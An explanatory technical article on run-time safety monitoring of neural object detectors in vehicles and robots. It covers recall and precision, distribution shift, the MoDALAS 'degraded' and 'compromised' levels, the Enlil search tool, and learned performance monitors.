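# Run-time safety monitoring of learned object detectors: degraded and compromised performance, and similarity to the training data

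## What does an object detector do, and why must it be watched in use?

An object detector is a program that lists the objects it finds in an image, with a position for each. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose internal numbers are adjusted during training on images in which people have marked the objects. *Object Detection in Computer Vision* (Rahaman, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists uses from self-driving cars and farm machinery to factory inspection and the search for tumours in medical scans. In several of these uses, a missed object can lead to injury, and the tests a detector passes before release cover only some of the conditions in which it will operate. Engineers therefore add a run-time monitor, a second component that checks during operation whether the rest of the system can rely on the detector's output. The monitor may give a simple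 alarm or a level such as "degraded" or "compromised", the terms used in the MoDALAS framework from Michigan State University.

### Boxes, scores and how to count errors

*Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring, 2026) describes a detector that a research car in Berlin uses to find objects at construction sites. The detector shrinks each camera frame to 640 by 352 pixels and searches it for barriers, traffic cones, and two classes of upright panel, "pass left" and "pass right". For each object, the network returns a rectangle (the bounding box), a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. One line of output might read "barrier, 0.83", followed by the coordinates of the box's corners. The network also produces many weak candidates, so the system discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold.

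Evaluators compare the detector's boxes with true boxes that people have drawn on the images. The usual test for a match is the overlap, or intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and one is 20 pixels to the side of the other, they share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their overlap is 0.67. The common minimum is 0.5, so this pair matches. Some evaluators use the distance between the centres instead, as *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) does. A predicted box that matches a real object is a true positive, and one that matches nothing is a false positive. A real object without a matching box is a false negative, or miss.

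Suppose a frame shows ten objects and, at a threshold of 0.25, the detector returns twelve boxes, nine of them correct. Precision, the share of returned boxes that are correct, is 9/12, or 0.75. Recall, the share of the objects present that the detector finds, is 9/10, or 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.70 might remove the three false alarms and two of the correct boxes, leaving seven boxes, all correct. Precision would then rise to 1.0 and recall would fall to 0.7.

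Wullrich and colleagues chose this trade-off because a false alarm can cause needless braking. With almost no threshold, their network found about 90% of the objects in the average class. At thresholds of 0.75 for barriers and 0.70 for the other classes, precision came close to 100%, while recall for barriers and left-hand panels fell to about 75%. They could accept the lower recall because most of the missed objects were far away, the car would see them again from closer up, and the network found all the relevant objects at the eleven Berlin sites where they tested the whole system. If a pedestrian steps out from behind one of those barriers, though, there may not be time for a second look.

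Research papers mostly report a different figure, mean average precision (mAP). The average precision for one class is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted as the threshold moves from high to low, and mAP is the mean over the classes. Rahaman and colleagues give an example with four classes at 0.85, 0.87, 0.89 and 0.92, which gives an mAP of 0.88. This figure is useful for comparing detectors, but it is a crude measure of safety because it includes thresholds that the finished system will never use and gives every class the same weight, whether cone or pedestrian.

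### What a test result covers

Developers normally collect one large set of images, train the detector on part of it and test it on the rest. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, identify a weakness in this routine, which is that the test images also come from the training distribution, the population of images, with its weather, places and objects, from which the training data came. The test score therefore estimates how well the detector will do on further images from that population. If the robot then works somewhere else, the score is no longer a reliable estimate of the detector's performance.

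The Berlin project shows how much the population matters even within a single subject. Wullrich and colleagues first trained on an American set of roadwork images, in which cones made up 68% of the labelled objects, partly because its makers had used a cone detector to pick many of the frames. German sites seldom use cones, and the team's own German images contained only 89 among more than 10,500 objects. The test set had only ten, so the 95% recall for cones is based on very few examples. The only misses were three cones behind a mesh fence, all in one training run.

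The share of training images without roadworks also mattered. For an early version of the network it was only 10%, and that version gave many false alarms on real drives. When the researchers raised the share above 60%, false positives fell by more than 80% on a test set with the same high share of such images.

The training distribution is distinct from the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which the designers intend the system to work. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the difference with a traffic sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may never be learned if the training set holds only a few examples. Even with adequate data, the network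 can fail to learn a sign because of how its developers tuned the training. The detector may therefore misread signs inside the design domain as well as those outside it.

Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) argue in *WorkIng* that design domains for road vehicles usually assume stable lane markings, predictable signs and steady traffic, and that work zones break all of these assumptions. When they recorded the same motorway corridor by day and by night, about a week apart, the layout had shifted slightly between drives. The *ROADWork Dataset* (2024) paper reports that leading foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data, did poorly on work zones, and that training on work-zone images raised average precision for work-zone objects by 26.2 points. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced the misses of two well-known detectors to five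 kinds of internal failure, and found a significantly different mix of these failures in robot data from the field than in the standard benchmarks.

### Fog is one kind of change, a zebra another

Images in operation can depart from the training distribution because familiar things look different, which researchers call covariate shift. In the notation of Hodge and colleagues, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Fog, for example, changes the pixels in an image of a barrier, but the correct label is still "barrier". Nightfall also causes covariate shift for a detector trained on daytime images, and a camera that has begun to blur can cause it too.

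Semantic shift is the appearance of object classes that the training data did not contain. The detector has no correct label for such an object. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), it either reports the object as a known class with a score above the threshold or ignores it. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) gives the example of a zebra that a detector may mistake for a horse. The label "horse" is probably good enough for a car to brake. The dangerous case is a zebra that the detector treats as background. Lowering the threshold does little to prevent this, because the confidence scores of unknown objects overlap heavily with those of background, as *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) shows.

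Researchers do not all use these terms in the same way. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses "semantic shift" only for known things with unusual attributes, such as an overturned truck, and calls a new class a "novelty", such as a dog that crosses the road in front of a network without a class for dogs. Much work on image classifiers counts only new classes as out-of-distribution (OOD) and treats covariate shift as in-distribution because, as *COOkeD* (2025) states, a classifier ought to cope with it. That convention suits a classifier benchmark, but a safety engineer cannot adopt it, because fog that hides half the pedestrians is a hazard whether or not the network ought to have coped. The useful sense of OOD for a monitor is the wider one, which covers any input that the training distribution would rarely or never produce.

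Even in the wide sense, "OOD" does not mean "wrong". Ferreira and colleagues argue that some OOD inputs do no harm and that some in-distribution inputs lead to errors. When they wrote, the best detector on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, reached an mAP of about 63% even on test images from the same source as its training images. They conclude that evaluators should grade a monitor on the wrong predictions it catches.

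### Nobody supplies the right answers on the road

A detector's misses and false alarms cannot be counted directly on the road, because counting them requires true boxes, which are not available there. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, contrast this with ordinary run-time checking, where the checking program can often read the true state of the system. For example, a lift controller can read from a switch whether the door is shut. A car has no comparable way to check whether a pedestrian is really there, so it cannot directly observe any of the errors that Cheng and colleagues list: an undetected object, a ghost object, a wrong class, or a box of the wrong size.

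People can supply the correct answers later, but it takes a lot of work. Wullrich and colleagues ran their early network on about 20 hours of recorded driving. To find its false alarms, they checked by hand the roughly 100,000 frames in which it had predicted something. This review would not have covered a construction site that the network missed from beginning to end.

A monitor has to work from indirect signs instead. It can compare the detector's output with data from another sensor, apply physical knowledge (a van does not vanish between two frames), check successive outputs against each other, or examine how the network produced its output. It also has to be quick, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in a second, and if the alarm comes too late, even full braking will not prevent a collision.

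### Why the confidence score is not enough

The detector attaches a confidence score to each box, but low scores do not warn of every error, partly because networks can give wrong answers high scores. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tested them on 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of these, the network gave a digit a probability between 0.95 and 1.

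Misses are a more basic problem because the score belongs to a box, and an object that the detector has missed may have no box at all. The output then looks the same as it would for an empty road. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, measured this difficulty for a detector that works on laser-scanner (LiDAR) data rather than camera images. In 918 of 6,019 test frames from the driving dataset nuScenes, the detector had missed at least one road user in the strip ahead of the car. They tried to identify those 918 frames by flagging frames whose highest score was low.

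Yatbaz and colleagues used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen frame with a miss gets a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen frame without one. The confidence score reached 0.436, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. They think the likely reason is that frames with misses tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame usually contains some object that the detector recognises with high confidence. Reversing the signal would give only 0.564. The highest score in a frame is a crude summary, and this is one detector on one dataset, so a more sophisticated use of the scores might work better. It would still have no score for a missed object, because the detector draws no box around it.

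### Where a monitor can look

Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, sort monitors by whether they observe the network's inputs, internal activations or outputs.

An input monitor examines the image before or while the detector processes it. A typical design trains a second network to compress and rebuild ordinary images, and raises an alarm when the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead uses the features of large pre-trained vision models, which makes the monitor independent of the network it monitors and lets it cover both covariate and semantic shift. MoDALAS also starts from the input, using a learned model called a behaviour oracle to predict the detector's performance level. Schotschneider and colleagues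 judge that input methods catch obvious anomalies but struggle with subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. The input monitors they describe in detail were tested on small benchmark images, including handwritten digits, which are very different from real street scenes.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes between image and answer. A simple activation monitor records the range of values that each internal unit takes on the training data and raises an alarm when a new image pushes a unit outside its range. TRIM instead reduces each channel of the detector's early and middle layers to five statistics, including the mean and maximum, and passes those from four successive frames to a small network that estimates whether the detector has missed something. On the same frames where the confidence score failed, TRIM reached an AUROC of 0.704. This is better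 than chance but still weak, since catching 95% of the frames with a miss meant also raising the alarm on 76% of the good frames. Schotschneider and colleagues say that activation methods give deeper insight into the causes of errors but often need a lot of computing power, although TRIM itself needs little. Activation methods also require access to the inside of the detector, which a carmaker that buys its detector from a supplier may not have.

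Output monitors use only the boxes and scores. They are the easiest to install, but they inherit the network's over-confidence. Some run the network several times with random parts switched off and measure how much the outputs vary. Distance scores, which measure how far an input lies from the training data, can instead be computed from the image or the network's activations. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every risk, and they recommend combining monitors.

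### Beside testing and formal verification

Monitoring is the newest of three ways to build trust in a detector; the other two are testing and formal verification. Testing checks one input at a time. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated region, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. The region is usually the set of all images that differ from a given one by no more than a small amount. Verification gives a much stronger guarantee in principle, but it does not yet work on detectors of useful size. *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on a sonar detector, calls the analysis of real-sized detection networks infeasible in most cases. The detector benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) replaces the main part of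 an older detector with a much smaller network and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels, while the Berlin roadwork frames have about 83 times as many pixels.

Even a larger proof would cover only small changes to known images, not a bank of fog or an unfamiliar animal. A monitor can respond to such things when they appear, for example by handing control to a simpler system or a human operator. But the monitor also depends on testing. TRIM's training labels and false-alarm figures both came from annotated drives, so the car can also encounter conditions outside the monitor's training distribution.

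## What do "degraded" and "compromised" mean?

"Degraded" and "compromised" describe how much worse an object detector performs in present conditions than it did when its developers validated it. The terms come from MoDALAS, a software framework for robots and vehicles with learned components. Langford, Chan and colleagues presented MoDALAS at a conference in October 2021 and published a longer version of the paper in the journal *Software and Systems Modeling* in 2023. In the journal article, a detector is degraded when its "statistical performance is less than ideal" and compromised when that performance is "unacceptable". Langford and colleagues use recall to measure this performance.

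### From a dust cloud to a level

The measurement takes place before the robot goes into use. The developers choose a condition whose appearance they can simulate but whose effect on the detector they do not know beforehand (a "known unknown"). Dust is the main example in the article. A program draws a dust cloud over a set of validation images, with one setting for the cloud's density and another for its intensity. The developers run the detector on the original images and on the dusty ones, and compare recall. The change in recall, written δ, determines the level:

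| Category | Level | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little impact | 0% ≤ δ < 5% |
| 1 | Degraded | 5% ≤ δ < 10% |
| 2 | Compromised | 10% ≤ δ |

A level therefore describes how one detector performs in one version of a condition. Light, medium and heavy dust can put the same detector at three different levels, and the same kind of raindrop can affect two detectors differently. In his doctoral dissertation, *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Langford (2022) simulated raindrops of random size and position on images from two driving datasets, KITTI and Waymo. Roughly one raindrop in six cut recall by more than 5% on KITTI, compared with about one in twenty on Waymo.

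The table and the prose of the journal article differ on a loss of exactly 10%. In the prose, "degraded" ends below 10% and "compromised" begins above it, so exactly 10% has no level. The table counts it as compromised. The dissertation contains the same slip. A loss of exactly 10 percentage points can easily occur, for example if the validation images show 200 pedestrians and the number found drops from 180 to 160. The table is the better guide for this case because it leaves no gap and is more cautious. For changes near 0%, the prose is better because it counts everything under 5% as little impact, whereas the table starts at 0% and so has no level for a thin haze in which recall happens to rise a little.

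### Percentage points or a share of the original recall?

The article gives no formula for δ, so "a 5% change in recall" could mean either a loss in percentage points, R − R′, or a relative loss, (R − R′)/R, where R is recall on the clear images and R′ is recall under the condition.

If the detector finds 180 of 200 pedestrians in clear air and 161 of the 200 in dust, its recall falls from 90% to 80.5%. The detector is degraded if the loss is measured in percentage points (9.5), but compromised if it is measured as a share of the original recall (10.6%). The rover in the MoDALAS demonstration would slow down under the first formula and stop under the second.

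"Change in recall" most naturally means a subtraction, so the thresholds are probably in percentage points. The choice between percentage points and relative loss matters more when the initial recall is low. On clear KITTI images, the detector in Langford's dissertation found 94% of vehicles but only 70% of pedestrians and cyclists. A relative loss of 10% is 9.4 points for vehicles and 7 points for pedestrians and cyclists, so the relative formula is stricter for the group the detector handles worst. Anyone who reuses these thresholds should state the formula with them.

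Under either formula, 200 pedestrians are too few to tell the levels apart reliably. If the dust only removes detections and each pedestrian is an independent trial, the 95% margin of error on the 9.5-point loss is about 4 points each way. The true loss could be between about 5.4 and 13.6 points, which covers most of "degraded" and part of "compromised". Reducing the margin to one point would require about 3,300 pedestrians, and probably more in practice, because a detector's results for people in the same image tend to be correlated.

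### What a loss of recall leaves out

The levels measure change from the validated performance, so a detector rated "little impact" can still be poor. If recall for pedestrians and cyclists on KITTI fell from 70% to 66%, the detector would be rated "little impact" even though it missed about a third of them. On Waymo, the corresponding detector found 91% of pedestrians and cyclists in clear images. If its recall fell 11 points to 80%, it would be rated "compromised", yet it would still find a larger share than the KITTI detector does in good weather. The comparison is rough because the two datasets may differ in difficulty, but the levels have little value unless someone has first established that the validated performance is acceptable.

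A small drop in recall can also mean a large increase in misses. In the dust example, misses nearly double, from 20 to 39, but the detector is only degraded on the percentage-point reading. The effect is stronger for detectors that start with higher recall. If recall drops from 99% to 94.1%, the loss is 4.9 points, which counts as "little impact", although the detector misses almost six times as many objects.

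Recall over all objects can hide a loss in one class. The KITTI detector's recall was 88% overall, 94% for vehicles and 70% for pedestrians and cyclists, so pedestrians and cyclists must have made up about a quarter of the objects. If recall for vehicles held steady, recall for the others could fall from 70% to just over 50% before the overall loss reached 5 points. In an earlier experiment in the dissertation, Langford used categories that guard against this. The category was "expected object misdetection" if overall recall fell by more than 5%, and "expected pedestrian misdetection" if it did not but recall for pedestrians fell by more than 1%. The three MoDALAS levels have no separate limit for pedestrians, which is a drawback for a robot that works among people. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a 2026 review of vehicle sensors, describes a more general form of this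 danger, in which average accuracy can stay acceptable while the errors are concentrated in rare combinations of distance, weather and object class.

Recall also does not depend on how near a missed object is, so missing a pedestrian eight metres ahead lowers it as much as missing a parked car at the end of the street. Evaluators can correct this by weighting each object by the danger it presents, then dividing the total weight of the objects found by the total weight of those present. For example, a scene might contain a nearby pedestrian with a weight of 10 and nine distant cars with a weight of 1 each. A detector that misses only the pedestrian has an ordinary recall of 90% but a weighted recall of 47%. If it misses one of the cars instead, ordinary recall is still 90%, but weighted recall is 95%. The weights are a matter of judgement, and the result can depend heavily on them.

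Recall does not count false detections. Suppose the detector finds nine of ten objects both in clear air and in dust, but the dust raises the number of false boxes from 3 to 30. Precision falls from 75% to 23%, but δ is zero and the level is "little impact". The rover would brake for obstacles that are not there. Enlil, the tool that Langford used to explore simulated conditions, can record precision as well as recall, so developers could add a limit on false boxes.

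Recall only partly reflects errors of position and class. *Why Object Detectors Fail* (Miller, 2022) describes TIDE, an error-analysis tool that sorts detector failures into six kinds: a wrong class, a wrong position, both together, a duplicate box, a box on empty background, and an object missed altogether. Duplicates and background boxes leave recall unchanged. Any of the other four can turn a real object into a false negative, so a loss of recall does not distinguish a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist from a pedestrian with no box. The difference matters on the road because a vehicle can at least steer around the mislabelled person. A smaller position error may not affect recall. If dust shifts a box so that its overlap with the true box drops from 0.9 to 0.55, the object still counts as found because the overlap is above the usual minimum of 0.5.

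The measured loss also depends on the confidence threshold. If dust lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.75 to 0.50, a system with a threshold of 0.25 keeps the box and one with a threshold of 0.70 discards it. The same dust could therefore have little impact on one system and compromise another that uses the same network. Developers need to measure the levels at the threshold the finished system will use, and again if they change it.

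Finally, the confidence scores may become misleading even if recall does not drop. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* notes that a model can improve in mean average precision and still become more overconfident when its input is corrupted. Rahaman and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to report failure rates and calibration error (the gap between a detector's confidence and how often it is right) alongside average precision.

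Recall loss is still a sensible first measure for a system whose worst failure is missing a person. It is simple to compute, and it measures missed objects, the error that a detector's own output is least likely to reveal. It is too coarse to use alone, and the most useful additions would be a separate limit for pedestrians and a limit on false boxes.

### A level describes the conditions, not the frame

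The developers measure δ over many images, but at run time the behaviour oracle assesses one image at a time. In the training procedure that Langford describes, each simulated image is labelled with the level that its dust cloud or raindrop produced over the whole set of test images. An empty road in heavy dust therefore gets the label "compromised", although there is nothing for the detector to miss. An image in light dust gets "little impact" even if the detector misses the only pedestrian in it.

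A prediction of "degraded" thus means that, in conditions like these, the detector loses between 5% and 10% of recall on average. The chance of a miss in a particular frame also depends on how many pedestrians are in it. With the figures from the dust example, and if misses are independent, the detector will miss the pedestrian in about 20% of frames that contain one. In frames with five pedestrians, it will miss at least one about 66% of the time. Even in clear air, where it detects each pedestrian with 90% probability, it will miss at least one of five 41% of the time.

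So the level cannot serve as an alarm for a missed object; raising that alarm is the task of a monitor such as TRIM. The level suits decisions that hold for some seconds, such as how fast to drive through a dust cloud, but helps little in deciding whether the road directly ahead is empty.

### Why three levels, and what else could replace them

Langford and his co-authors call the levels "application-specific" and leave the user to define them for the task and the component. They say the right number of levels depends partly on how many alternative responses the system has. Their rover has three responses, so it would have no use for a fourth level. It can carry on as normal, slow down and keep a greater distance from objects, or stop.

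The same goes for the limits of 5% and 10%, which the article gives as an example and does not derive from accident data or stopping distances. There is no reason for a small rover on a fenced site and a lorry on a motorway to have the same limits. Another system can use the three-part structure, but the numbers would have to be justified again for that system.

Alternatively, developers can compute the average precision for each annotated frame, choose a critical value, and train a monitor to predict which frames will fall below it. This method removes the mismatch between an average and a single image, and it accounts for false boxes. It works less well when a frame contains very few objects. With a single pedestrian in view, average precision is 1 if the detector finds that person with no false box ranked higher, and 0 if it misses the person. Average precision is undefined for a frame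 with no objects, so developers need a separate rule for false boxes in those frames.

Another option is to grade the danger directly. For each object, the developers multiply the probability of a miss by the harm that would follow, which depends on speed and distance, and add up the results. A child at the kerb therefore adds much more to the total than a distant car. The sum is straightforward on annotated images but harder on the road, because the detector may not have found the objects that matter most, and the monitor has no list of them. The developers would have to rely on another sensor or assume that somebody might be standing just beyond the visible range.

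MoDALAS already has a way to soften the hard steps between levels. It uses RELAX, a language for requirements that a system may satisfy by degrees. In the article's example, tyre pressure fully satisfies its requirement at 221 kilopascals, and the degree falls linearly from 1 there to 0 at 207 or 235. Developers could treat recall in the same way, with a degree of 1 for no loss and 0 for a loss of 10 points. Losses of 4.9 and 5.1 points would then score 0.51 and 0.49, although the table puts them in different levels. But the system must still decide whether to slow down, and the article turns degrees back into a yes or no with a threshold such as 0.5.

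The simplest alternative is a binary verdict on whether the input is out-of-distribution. This has the great practical advantage of not requiring developers to measure recall under each condition, but it indicates unfamiliarity rather than performance. A van in an unusual colour and a thick dust cloud may both count as unfamiliar, though only the cloud hides pedestrians. Developers can divide a distance score into several bands, but these correspond to levels of performance only if tests show that recall falls as the distance grows. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes the value of such scores to their link to a concrete response, such as a lower speed or a greater following distance. A binary verdict can trigger only one such response.

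### Other uses of the same words

Engineers also use "degraded" to describe equipment. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* groups sensor failures, software malfunctions and deteriorating actuators (the parts that move a vehicle) under "faults and degradations". In the MoDALAS sense, dust in the air can degrade a detector even when every part works as its maker intended. The rover's rules treat equipment status and detector performance separately. One condition checks that the camera or laser scanner is switched on, and others respond to the detector's predicted performance level.

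The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) makes a similar separation. It classifies reports of disengagements, when automated driving ends and a human takes over. Its five most common causes include "inaccurate object detection" and "hardware issue" as separate entries. The entries generally describe what the system failed to do, because the reports seldom give enough information to trace the root cause. A scratched lens could plausibly be listed under either entry, since it is a hardware fault that also lowers recall.

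"Degraded" may also describe the image. Researchers call a blurred or foggy picture degraded whether or not the detector performs worse on it. For example, a light haze can degrade every image from a camera but have little effect on recall.

"Degraded" can also describe a mode in which a whole vehicle or robot operates. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* lists switching to a "degraded operating mode" among the possible responses to an unfamiliar input. In *Sensing the Action*, a 2026 review of robots that handle objects, degraded operation means continuing with the sensors that still work. If sensor m is unreliable with probability p_m, and one working sensor is enough, the robot can continue with probability 1 minus the product of all the p_m. For a camera with a 5% probability of being unreliable and a depth sensor with a 10% probability, the result is 99.5%.

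This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, but thick dust can easily blind both at once. It also has no term for the detector, so a camera that delivers sharp pictures of an unfamiliar place may count as fully reliable even while the detector misses half the people in them. A car with a compromised camera detector might continue normally for a time if radar and laser scanner cover the same area, and a car with a good detector might enter a degraded mode because its brakes are overheating.

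"Compromised" is the more misleading word, because in computer security it means that an attacker has gained access to a system or control over it. In MoDALAS, a heavy dust cloud is enough to compromise a detector, and the detector is no longer compromised once the dust settles, without any repair. A security breach, on the other hand, may not show up in recall. An intruder could alter a network so that it overlooks only people in one particular jacket and performs as validated on everyone else, and the impact would be small by the MoDALAS measure.

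## How can a monitor learn to predict the detector's state?

A vehicle in traffic has no annotated images from which to measure recall, so developers train the monitor beforehand. They run the detector on many annotated images, record how well it does, and train a second model to predict that result from information the vehicle will have while driving. They can get examples of poor performance by simulating weather or by collecting the detector's ordinary mistakes. They must also decide whether the monitor should predict average performance in a condition, as the MoDALAS levels require, or the detector's success on a single frame.

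### How Enlil finds its training cases

The tool Enlil builds behaviour oracles for MoDALAS. Langford and his supervisor, Betty Cheng, presented it at the SEAMS conference in 2021, and Langford describes it in detail in his dissertation. The user supplies the adjustable parameters of a condition, the performance measures, the categories to predict, and a procedure that draws the condition onto images and runs the detector. Rainfall has four parameters: the angle, density and intensity of the streaks, and a seed that varies their pattern. Fog has two parameters and lens flare has seven. A complete set of parameter values, such as the position, radius and blur of a raindrop, is called a "context".

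Drawing the values at random is the simplest way to collect contexts, but it gives a lopsided sample. Langford sorted contexts into the categories he used before the MoDALAS levels: object misdetection, pedestrian misdetection and successful detection. For random lens flares on Waymo images, the ratio was about 1:8:50. A monitor's training data would therefore include hardly any of the most harmful flares.

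Enlil instead runs a separate search for each category, using evolutionary computation, which is modelled on breeding. The search starts from a population of random contexts. In every generation, Enlil selects some contexts, mixes their parameter values and changes a few values at random. It draws each new context onto a set of images, runs the detector and measures precision and recall. It then discards contexts outside the wanted category and archives the most unusual of the rest.

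Enlil measures how unusual a context is by combining the context's parameter values with the detector's measured performance and computing the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours in the archive. If k is 2, a raindrop whose nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.2. A raindrop with neighbours at 0.4 and 0.6 scores 0.5, so it takes precedence. The archive for each category therefore fills with raindrops that look different but have the same kind of effect on the detector.

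The search tests far fewer candidates than random drawing would. For KITTI, Enlil tried 1,691 candidates to fill an archive of 1,200 fog contexts, with a third in each category. Langford projected that random drawing would need 15,285. For lens flares on Waymo, Enlil tried 1,409 candidates, compared with a projected 24,233 for random drawing. Enlil took about an hour longer per trial than random drawing on a single workstation, but this matters little because the search runs before release.

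### From the image to a context, and from the context to a category

The archived contexts become training data for the behaviour oracle, a neural network with four parts. The first part separates the disturbance, such as the raindrop, from the rest of the image. The second, a ResNet (a common type of image network), reduces the disturbance to a list of features. The third, a small network, estimates the context's parameters from these features, and the fourth assigns a category to the estimate.

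Each training example consists of an altered image, the parameter values that produced it, and the category that Enlil measured for those values. Langford first trains the part of the network that assigns the category. He then freezes that part and trains the network to estimate the parameters by minimising the mean squared error of its estimates. This order makes the features describe the weather, because errors in the category no longer influence them.

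The design makes the output easier to check because the oracle returns both the category and an estimate such as "raindrop at upper left, radius 20% of the image width", which an engineer can compare with the picture. But the category depends only on that estimate, so the traffic in the scene does not directly affect it.

### How often the oracle is right

Langford tested the oracles on separate images with randomly drawn contexts. He averaged the accuracy over the three categories, so guessing would score about 33%. With archives of 1,200 contexts, the results in per cent were:

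| Condition | KITTI, Enlil | KITTI, random | Waymo, Enlil | Waymo, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 88.3 | 63.4 | 85.1 | 79.8 |
| Raindrop on the lens | 85.6 | 77.5 | 72.8 | 63.3 |
| Lens flare | 81.6 | 70.0 | 67.0 | 51.4 |
| Rainfall | 63.4 | 57.6 | 59.6 | 49.4 |

Enlil's contexts produced the better oracle in every row. Its large lead for fog on KITTI comes from the pedestrian category. The oracles trained on random fog never identified that category correctly, whatever the archive size, while the one trained on Enlil's largest archive was right in 90.1% of those cases.

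The oracle raises many false alarms that the averages don't show. For rainfall on KITTI, it recognised harmless rain only 27.3% of the time and predicted a misdetection for the rest. For lens flares on Waymo, it recognised 80.3% of the harmless ones. At a ratio of 1:8:50, a sample of 59 random flares contains 50 harmless ones, and about 10 of these would set off an alarm. Only nine are harmful, so even an oracle that caught all nine would be wrong in more than half of its alarms. Real flares may follow a different ratio, which a developer would need to know before choosing how readily the oracle should warn.

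All these figures come from weather simulated by the same procedures that produced the training images. Langford also tried an oracle on two Waymo photographs with real raindrops on the lens, and it predicted a misdetection for both. This is encouraging, but two photographs are too few to establish an error rate, and neither could show whether the oracle raises false alarms on harmless drops. The accuracies also do not carry over directly to "little impact", "degraded" and "compromised", because the tests used Langford's earlier categories.

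### Speed signs in haze and blur

Langford trained a separate oracle for each condition, so his tests do not cover fog and raindrops together. A University of York method, described in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024), includes such combinations in the training data. Vardal and colleagues argue that a monitor need not know whether rain, fog or dirt has degraded an image, as long as it can predict the effect on the model. They therefore simulate the resulting changes to the image, such as blur, noise and a shift in colour.

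Their experiment used an image classifier, which assigns one label to a whole picture, and so it leaves out the detector's task of finding objects. The classifier recognised seven German speed limits, from 30 to 120 km/h, in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and was right about 98% of the time on 4,110 clear test images. Vardal and colleagues altered these images with haze and blur. For haze, they mixed every pixel x with a haze colour C:

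x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

Here ε is the strength of the haze, from 0 for none to 1 for a uniform sheet of colour. If the haze has a brightness of 200 and ε is 0.4, a dark pixel of 50 becomes 110 and a bright one of 250 becomes 230. The difference between them shrinks from 200 to 120, which makes the digits on the sign harder to read. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

After looking at the first altered images, the researchers lowered the maximum strengths to 0.8 for haze and 0.6 for blur to keep the pictures realistic. They then combined five strengths of haze with five of blur and applied each of the 25 combinations to the whole dataset, which produced 102,750 images. They ran the classifier on each of the 25 copies and gave every image in a copy the same label, based on the classifier's accuracy on that copy. The label was normal operation for the 15 copies with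 at least 70% accuracy, limited speed for the seven between 40% and 70%, and an end to automated driving for the three below 40%.

These limits apply to absolute accuracy, whereas the MoDALAS limits apply to a drop in performance. A sign classifier whose accuracy falls from 98% to 71% therefore still counts as normal. The method would work equally well with stricter limits or with recall instead of accuracy.

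The monitor is a second neural network, trained to predict the label from the altered image alone. Vardal and colleagues trained it on 82,200 images, and it was right on 92% of the 20,550 test images. A monitor that always predicted "normal" would have scored 60%, because 15 of the 25 copies had that label.

The test was also easier than real driving. The researchers shuffled the images before splitting them, so the same sign could appear in both the training and test sets with different amounts of haze, and all 25 combinations appeared in both. The 92% therefore measures how well the monitor recognises strengths of haze and blur it has already seen. A stricter test would keep some signs and some strengths out of training.

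The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of effects. Using six effects instead of two, again at five strengths each, would produce 15,625 copies and about 64 million images. A search like Enlil's could find a smaller set of useful combinations.

### Reading the detector's own features

A monitor can also learn from the mistakes a detector makes on ordinary photographs, without simulation. It then predicts whether the detector has done badly on a particular frame, usually from the detector's activations (its internal features).

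Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, built an early monitor of this kind. They trained a Faster R-CNN detector to find people and cars in KITTI or in BDD100K, another driving dataset. They then computed mAP for each frame in data the detector had not trained on, and labelled the worst frames, a fixed percentage of the total, as failures. The monitor used the last convolutional layer of the detector's backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. They reduced each channel of this layer to its mean, maximum and standard deviation, and a small classifier estimated the probability of failure from these values.

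On new KITTI frames, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.902 with the smaller of two backbones and 0.846 with the larger. On BDD100K, it reached 0.820 and 0.795. When Rahman and colleagues trained the detector and monitor on one dataset and tested them on the other, the AUROC ranged from 0.587 to 0.856.

They also reported that the monitor warned of 52% to 66% of failures within a dataset and 79% to 82% across datasets. The higher rates across datasets do not necessarily mean that the monitor works better in unfamiliar surroundings. One cross-dataset pairing combined a warning rate of 81.4% with the AUROC of 0.587, which is possible only if the monitor also raised the alarm on at least 28% of the good frames, and probably many more.

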